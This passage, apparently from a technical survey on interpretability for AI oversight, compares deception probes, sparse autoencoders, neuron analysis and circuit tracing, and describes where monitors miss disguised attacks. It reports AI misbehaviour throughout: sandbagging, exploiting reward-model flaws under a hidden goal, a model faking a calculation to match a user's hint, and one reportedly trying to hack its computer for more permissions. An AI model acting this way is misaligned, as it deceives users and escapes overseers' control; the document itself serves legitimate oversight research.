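If the activations contain the information but the probe reads it along the wrong direction, restricting which directions the probe can use may help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They first rewrote the activations in terms of principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the top 100.

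They then searched for a small set of components that would let a probe trained on role-play do well on each test. With 8 to 15 components, the probe did nearly as well as one trained on the test data itself. But the search used labelled examples from the test, which an overseer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have. So they also asked a language model to describe each component from the training examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and to judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This method selected 19 components. The table gives AUROCs for the two harder tests.

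| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components the language model chose | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test data, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choices closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. The components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, which suggests the probe relied on surface features of the role-play data. These results come from one small model and one training set.

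Al Zami and colleagues asked models to play deceptive and honest roles, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of role. They used no examples of lying. On Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 when transferred across datasets, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. On Qwen 2.5 72B, it did worse than those probes, with 0.453 against 0.559.

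The first direction also responded largely to wording. Among replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", some true and some false, it separated the lies on Llama no better than the best random directions. For these cases, Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question and took the difference between the two sets' average activations, which should reflect whether the model knows the answer.

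On the identical replies, this direction had an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the range for random directions. It narrowly beat random directions on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The idea could suit the coding agent. An overseer could insert the same word, "fixed", after functions the agent knows are broken and after functions whose correctness the agent can't determine, then contrast the two.

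Al Zami and colleagues compared six lie detectors on four models. With thresholds strict enough to limit false alarms to 1% of each dataset's honest answers, every detector missed more than half of the lies on every model.

### Probes on agents

Most of these tests involve conversation, but *AgentDecept* (2026) covers agents that use tools under pressure, which makes it closer to the leap-year case. The researchers replayed records of Gemini at work through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on GLM's activations. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification. At a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9%.

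This result is good for ranking but poor for an overseer who can tolerate few false alarms. It also can't show that probes reveal private knowledge. GLM had only Gemini's transcript, so GLM's activations could not contain anything that Gemini knew but left out. The probe was, in effect, a transcript monitor that took little compute. An overseer who wants to learn what the leap-year agent believed has to read the agent's own activations.

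### Probes in Gemini

Google has gone further and put probes into a product, though for a different purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. They read the user's prompt, not the model's reply, and the study does not test whether Gemini is deceiving anyone. A deception probe would raise much the same engineering problems.

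The worst of these problems was prompt length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden among whole code repositories, in prompts that were often nearly a million tokens long.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
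| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The first three rows show the toy example's trade-off at full scale. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token as well as how to score it. In the version that Kramár and colleagues chose, the probe computes a weighted average for every window of ten consecutive tokens:

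v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its weight. The prompt's score is the highest score of any window. A short attack can fill a window even in a long prompt, and a single odd token is less likely to raise an alarm. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds to reflect how rare attacks are, and their error measure weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. By this measure, the chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes matched medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the computation.

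Probes and language-model monitors also work well together. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's result for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything, although the error bars are wide.

Neither monitor was robust to disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. While a user can only change the prompt, training can change the activations themselves. A developer who trains a model against a probe should expect the model to become either more honest or better at evading the probe, the two outcomes named in the title of Cundy and Gleave's 2025 paper, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

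## Looking for individual features

A probe can only find what its training labels describe. An overseer who suspects that a coding agent has learned a bad behavior, but doesn't know which one, has no labels for training a probe. The alternative is to break activations into parts, name the parts and see which are active. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of features.

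### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a value for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc has one row of weights per feature and b_enc one constant per feature. Because of the ReLU, each feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those values:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

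Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and b_dec is a constant offset. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect its activations at one layer, and adjust the weights and constants to make this loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total value of the active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all the values and doubling the lengths of all the directions.

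Suppose an activation has two numbers and equals (1.2, 1.6) at the word "fixed". The dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding 1.2 times feature 1 to 1.6 times feature 2 rebuilds the activation exactly, and so does 2 times feature 3. With λ = 0.1, the first description has a loss of 0.28 and the second a loss of 0.20, so training favours the second. The encoder must then learn to leave feature 1 off, although the activation points partly along its direction. Encoder weights of (1, −0.75) for feature 1 would keep it off, since 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0.

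This penalty also makes the values slightly too small. A value of 1.95 for feature 3 gives a loss of 0.1975, a little lower than the exact value does. Many newer SAEs avoid this problem by penalising the number of active features instead of their total value. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this only controls the average number of active features. Two features that are each active on 5% of tokens receive the same total penalty as one active on 10% and one that is never active. Some features end up active on more than 10% of tokens, and people often can't make sense of them.

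### How a feature gets its label

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually show a language model passages in which the feature is strongly active, passages in which it is weakly active, and random passages in which it is off, and ask it what distinguishes them. They then test the description by giving a model only that description and having it estimate how active the feature will be in new passages. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

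An average of these scores can mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most features each represent one pair of adjacent words, while a small number of uninterpretable features represent everything else. Its average score would be excellent. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

Individual labels can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an overseer who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. A search for "deception" could miss a relevant feature in the same way.

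### Features as alarms and as search tools

To use a feature as an alarm, an overseer picks one with a suitable label, such as "hard-coded answer", and records its highest value while the agent writes its patch. They set the threshold using honest runs, as they would for a probe. An overseer who has labelled runs doesn't need the feature labels. They can compute each feature's average value in special-cased runs and in honest ones, then train a small classifier, called a sparse probe, on the few features whose averages differ most.

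The overseer can use the dictionary to search for differences between two sets of runs, or two versions of a model, without deciding in advance what to look for. They rank all the features by how much each one differs between the two, then read the labels at the top of the list. For example, they might compare runs that drew user complaints with runs that didn't, and find a feature for test files high on the list.

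With so many features, some will differ by luck. If the dictionary has 131,072 features and an unrelated feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the overseer's test, about 131 unrelated features will pass. Repeating the test on fresh runs removes nearly all of them, so the overseer should hold some runs back for the repeat test.

### Features compared with plain probes

Researchers had reason to think sparse probes might work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar cases. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activation and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A sparse probe, which is limited to a few meaningful features, might ignore those patterns.

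Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they compared sparse probes trained on 16 or 128 features with five standard kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations.

Their comparison imitates a practitioner's choice of method. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, first with only the baselines available and then with sparse probes added. With plenty of balanced training data, a sparse probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, reducing one class to only 5% of the data, or flipping up to half the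 labels. Sparse probes brought no meaningful gain in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance because they were in another language, sparse probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE features, using each feature's highest value across the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they copied the Anthropic method on 60 tasks, the win rate of sparse probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. Against a baseline that could also use the whole text, the win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from the unfair comparison.

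Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied one safety task, detecting harmful user requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with other jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

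Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ rather than the originals, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap between sparse and ordinary probes. Another possible reason is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts. A third is that a dictionary may contain accidental patterns as readily as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to pick out the real ones. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and moved most of its effort to other work.

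Harmful requests come from the user, so neither study tested whether features reveal a model's own deception. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested this on Gemma 2 27B. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 examples from a separate dataset of lies and honest replies, once with the raw activations at layer 31 and once with a dictionary of 131,072 features at the same layer. To estimate the best result they could expect, they also trained a probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half. For that probe, they used the activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression probes.

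| Type of lie in the test | Trained on other lies: activations | Trained on other lies: features | Trained on the test's own lies: activations | Trained on the test's own lies: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
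| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The paper concludes that SAE features perform about as well as raw activations. In the two middle columns, this is mostly because both fail, with three of the four results at or below chance. The last two columns are a better comparison because the probes work there, and using features still doesn't improve the results or make them much worse. Apollo Research had earlier found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

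An overseer with labelled runs of the leap-year agent should therefore train an ordinary probe. Building a dictionary first takes a lot of resources, and the evidence gives little reason to expect a better alarm from it.

### Detecting a known problem and discovering an unknown one

All of these comparisons start with a concept and labelled examples of it, which suits a probe best. Training fits the probe's direction to the label. The SAE learned its directions before anyone chose the label, in order to reconstruct activations from only a few features at a time. Its directions are therefore unlikely to fit the label better than the probe's, at least when there are enough examples.

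An overseer trying to discover unknown problems has no label to start from. They don't know whether the agent special-cases tests, flatters its users or does something nobody has thought of, and a list of named features can suggest which question to ask. A feature dictionary might be worth having for this purpose even if it makes a poor alarm. An alarm has to be right on almost every run to avoid overwhelming reviewers with false positives, whereas a search tool has to show an investigator one true lead, and false leads take some hours to check.

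The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The model also exploited flaws it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

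Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. This shows that an audit can succeed, but it is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appears, because the three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, which included the documents about reward models. In follow-up work, Marks and colleagues found that searching the data by meaning, with no access to the model's internals, was a strong alternative to searching it with features. An overseer who rents a model from another company would have neither the weights nor the training data.

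OpenAI used an SAE to explain a known failure called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues looked at the features whose values rose most after the fine-tuning and found several for "misaligned personas". The most important, a toxic persona, was active on the words of morally dubious characters in the original training text. Adding its direction to the activations made an aligned model misbehave, and subtracting it made a misaligned one behave better.

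This intervention is stronger evidence than a label and a correlation would be. The feature's activity also helped to predict which fine-tuned models would be misaligned, so a feature discovered this way can be used for detection. A company that fine-tunes a coding agent on its own repositories, some of which contain sloppy code, could check that feature after each round of fine-tuning. However, Wang and colleagues already knew that the models were misbehaving, and the SAE helped them find a cause. Finding misbehaviour that nobody has noticed is a further step.

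A feature can also be active during bad behavior without causing it. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used an SAE to study cases in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time, so Anthropic tried blocking them, but the model became more aggressive. The features were apparently part of thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". An alarm on the same features would probably have flagged careful runs as well as reckless ones.

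Individual features have most routinely been useful for finding flaws in datasets. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They fixed this before training anything, so the SAE contributed to the ordinary probe's score of 0.999. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature that seemed to distinguish AI-written from human text was responding to full stops, because the AI texts more often ended with one. They also found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that didn't match the labels of a standard grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models marked a quarter of those labels as wrong.

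In both of their cases, though, they could have made the same discovery with logistic regression, by looking at the texts it scored highest. It is also unclear whether a simpler method would have worked as well in the larger audits. A search tool is worth using only if an investigator finds more with it than without it, and a fair test has to give the investigator a good alternative, as *Pando* does by letting investigators question the model directly.

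An overseer who searches the leap-year agent's features and finds no sign of special-casing can't easily tell whether the agent is honest, the relevant feature is mislabeled, or the dictionary lacks that feature. If the overseer does find a sign, they can test new patches on new dates and use the results as labels to train an ordinary probe for daily use.

### Features that split, vanish or change

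The dictionary may lack a feature because of how SAEs learn. In the two-number example, suppose the model represents "test file" along (1, 0) and "expected value" along (0, 1), and combines them later. When the two occur together in the right proportion, the SAE activates only feature 3, because training penalizes one active feature less than two. Feature 3 gives the right numbers but misses that the model represents the two concepts separately.

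Training a dictionary to use few active features can also keep a feature off in some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for "expected test value" and a narrower one for "expected date". Both apply to a date, but training favors activating only one. If the narrower feature's direction comes to include the general one's, the general feature can stay off whenever the expected value is a date. An alarm on "expected test value" would then work on most projects but miss the leap-year agent.

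A concept can also split into several narrow features, and their labels may not show how narrow they are. Kantamneni and colleagues traced one of their failures to a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". Its AUROC for detecting the phrase was 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and found that the feature was most active in English and completely inactive on the French phrase. An overseer who had tested the feature only on English text would have thought it close to perfect.

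Two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that SAE features are not a unique way of dividing up activations. They also cite a 2026 study in which individual features varied between separately trained SAEs, but the subspaces they occupied recurred. A subspace is the set of activations that a group of directions can produce in combination. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), although the two pairs have no direction in common. This favours monitoring a group of features over monitoring a single one. An overseer who retrains the dictionary also can't assume that a "hard-coded answer" feature from the old one still exists.

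Some of these faults may be fixable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw promise in Matryoshka SAEs, which substantially reduced absorption through a modest change to the training loss. But Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, of which the Matryoshka SAE was the latest. They found that newer designs were only slightly better for probing, and the trend was not statistically significant.

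### The case for single neurons

Neurons avoid the problems of learning a dictionary because they are already part of the model. Everyone who studies the model finds the same neurons, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. Researchers gave them up because they seemed unreadable. In 2023, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

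Cammarata argues that better tools and newer models have changed the findings about individual neurons. The evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, which treat a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate "poles". By Cammarata's estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and on how much weight weak activations get.

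Cammarata also says that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and expanded from it during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says the image neuron that responds to both cats and cars, long the standard example of an unreadable neuron, was detecting a V shape common to both.

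Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which explains why it is active on prompts that otherwise look unrelated. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

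Neurons with a single output can still have several meanings for an overseer. An alarm on that neuron would go off during discussion of the cracking program, but also during Bible study. Likewise, a neuron that always helps the agent write a constant could be active both for a special-cased date and for the number of days in February.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is an informal essay. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Keeping the most active 7.8% of neurons in those MLPs and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Research agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. From a description alone, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether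 the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. An overseer needs to tell a special-cased constant from a legitimate one, which could be much harder than telling a passage about Colorado from a random one. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

The 7.8% figure comes from one model, and Tigges and colleagues left untouched one MLP that handles every token. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. An investigator therefore has more neurons to read to account for one token in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear. SAEs may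 have no advantage here, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

Other researchers doubt that readable neurons would help much. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what most of the parts respond to falls far short of knowing what they do together.

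In the first safety tests of neurons, as in those of SAEs, the results depended on whether the competing method was trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labels. They would be useful for a new problem, before anyone has collected examples.

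Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in models by fine-tuning, including backdoors, which stay hidden until a trigger appears. The method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This is possible because fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but keeps its place in the network. The comparison requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour. A company that fine-tuned the leap-year agent itself would have one, but there may be no such version if the agent learned to special-case tests during its original training.

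## Tracing circuits

An active feature may be driving a behaviour, restraining it or having no effect on it. The security-risk features in Claude Mythos Preview were active while it tried to hack its computer, yet they seem to have restrained it. Circuit tracing aims to show what each feature contributed. For the leap-year agent, it might show whether a constant in the patch came from the test file or from a calculation with dates.

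The best-developed method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output token and how much each feature contributed to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's procedure.

### From a prompt to a graph

Suppose one of the three tests expects 60 days between 1 January and 1 March 2024. The agent has written `return` inside an `if` statement, and an investigator wants to know why the next token was "60".

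The investigator first needs a version of the network built from readable parts. An SAE won't do, because it describes an activation at one point and not how the next MLP transforms it. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

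a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the values of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero.

On a small 18-layer model, the substitute with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded those that were easy for the model. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add back what the substitute misses as "error nodes". They also keep the original attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. The substitute's output then matches the original's exactly, although it may be produced by a different mechanism.

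With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. A source s contributes to a target t

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's value and w_{s→t} is the total weight of the direct routes between them. With invented numbers, the input to a feature for "write the expected value" might be:

| Source | Value × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for "the test expects 60" | 2.0 × 0.75 | 1.5 |
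| Feature for the leap-year rule | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Error node | | 0.3 |

The first feature supplies 75% of the total.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so most have to go. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs, convert each node's inputs to shares that add up to 1, and put the shares in a matrix A. The influence of one node on another over paths of every length is then

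B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If "the test expects 60" supplies 75% of the input to "write the expected value", which in turn supplies 80% of the input to the output "60", the two-step path has an influence of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A direct connection worth 0.1 would bring the total influence of "the test expects 60" to 0.7. The leap-year rule supplies 10% of the input to "write the expected value", so its influence is only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and it might be pruned. The default settings remove about 90% of nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The investigator then reads the remaining features and groups similar ones by hand.

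The graph describes a substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model, and the investigator has to test it on the real model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested a graph this way on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

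### A calculation that started from the answer

In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine directly, but it wrote out the steps as if it had, giving the cosine as 0.8.

In the graph, the "4" from the hint and the "5" from the upcoming multiplication led to features for dividing 4 by 5, and these led to 0.8. The model had worked backwards to a cosine that would produce the user's answer. Suppressing any group of features in this path weakened the later groups, and suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8. With no hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. For the square root of 0.64, the graph did show the model finding the root of 64.

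The text presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation. A reader with a calculator could tell that this is wrong (the cosine is about 0.76 in radians), but not where the number came from. Changing the hint reveals much more and requires no access to the model's internals. When Lindsey and colleagues did this, the cosine reasoning always ended at the suggested answer, while the square root stayed correct. The graph adds the hidden division by 5 and evidence that it happened before the model wrote down the cosine.

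The graph does not show why the model used the hint in the first place. The researchers also chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, which an overseer often won't have. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### What a graph leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns seriously limits what a graph can show in the leap-year case. Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The same problem occurs when a model copies a word. If it completes "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph leads back to an earlier "Sally" but omits how the model found it. Writing "60" from a test file is largely copying,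 so a graph could probably trace the constant to the file but might not show why the agent looked there instead of working from the leap-year rule.

Error nodes can hide the mechanism too. When a model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs also show only active features. Suppose the agent usually warns users about untested dates, and something suppressed the warning this time. The warning feature would be missing from the graph unless the investigator thought to add it. Comparing the run with an honest one, in which the feature is active, would help the investigator find it.

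### When an algorithm matches a network

Intervening on a few features tests parts of an explanation, while causal abstraction is a stricter standard for the whole explanation. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and intervening on a variable always gives results that match those of the corresponding intervention on that part.

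XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes V ("at least one input is 1") and W ("not both are 1"), and outputs 1 if both hold. On inputs (0, 0), V is 0 and W is 1, so the output is 0. Replacing V with its value from a run on (1, 0), which is 1, changes the output to 1. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher runs it on (0, 0) while copying in the activations of the neurons thought to represent V from a run on (1, 0), and checks whether the network also outputs 1. Interchange accuracy is the fraction of many such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

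For the coding agent, the algorithm might be "read the expected value, then write it". An investigator could run the agent with a test that expects 61, copy the activations thought to hold that value into the original run, and see whether the agent writes 61.

Several different explanations can fit the same network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every possible location for an algorithm. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places. When they started from circuits instead, many different subnetworks reproduced XOR without error, and each had several valid interpretations.

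Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose one neuron is high when only the first input is 1, and another is high when only the second input is 1. If high means "true" for both neurons, the network computes whether at least one is true. If low means "true" for both, it computes whether at least one is false. These interpretations use different logic gates to describe the same computation.

The existence of several explanations for the same behaviour matters more when one involves deception and another doesn't. An investigator might find a circuit for an agent's use of the word "fixed" that passes every check and includes a step labelled "reassure the user", while another circuit with a step labelled "tests pass" might fit equally well. Nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a large model, so the investigator should construct the most plausible innocent explanation and look for an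 intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict or control behaviour. An overseer can block special-casing without a unique explanation, but needs one to accuse the agent of lying.

### Circuits behind a hidden goal

The strongest circuit study of a hidden goal uses the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those flaws that was active in each of 100 short prompts formatted as conversations with an assistant. Without that formatting, it was active in only one of them. Training apparently tied the goal to the assistant character, whatever the topic.

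One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model had never received a reward for writing such poems. In the graph, the flaw features combined with poetry features to start such a verse. Suppressing the flaw features cut the probability of starting one from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the model urged the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

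Chocolate in recipes had a different explanation. Training had rewarded it directly, and the main paths ran from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate" without passing through the flaw features. The model had learned a habit alongside its general aim, but the aim still contributed. Suppressing the flaw features changed its suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. An overseer would similarly want to know whether the coding agent has a habit of writing "fixed" or a broader aim of getting high scores. Behaviour on unfamiliar tasks can help to distinguish a habit from an aim, but the graph showed both contributing to a single answer.

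However, the researchers already knew the goal and had trained their transcoder on text that included the documents describing the supposed flaws, so they explained a hidden goal rather than discovering one. Finding the mechanism also does not settle where a goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that if training, a prompt or the surrounding software already supplies an objective that explains the deception, the behaviour is not evidence that the model has a further objective of its own.

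A more recent study of deception gives weaker evidence. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They counted withholding the word as deception. From the graphs they collected 112 features linked to concealment, keeping those that changed the outcome when strengthened or suppressed. Two of these features, one for secrecy and one for obscuring information, had the most connections to the others. Suppressing both made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Suppressing other pairs from the ten most common features did so in 45.8% of cases on average.

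So the connections helped identify influential features. But the model was obeying an instruction. All the comparison features also came from the same list of 112, so the study doesn't establish how much effect equally large changes to unrelated features would have had. Strengthening the ten most common features also made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had kept it secret, the opposite of what a deception feature should do. Lim and colleagues used one fixed, large change in strength, which may simply have disrupted the model.

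### Models trained to have readable circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). It trained small transformers on Python code and kept most of their weights at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

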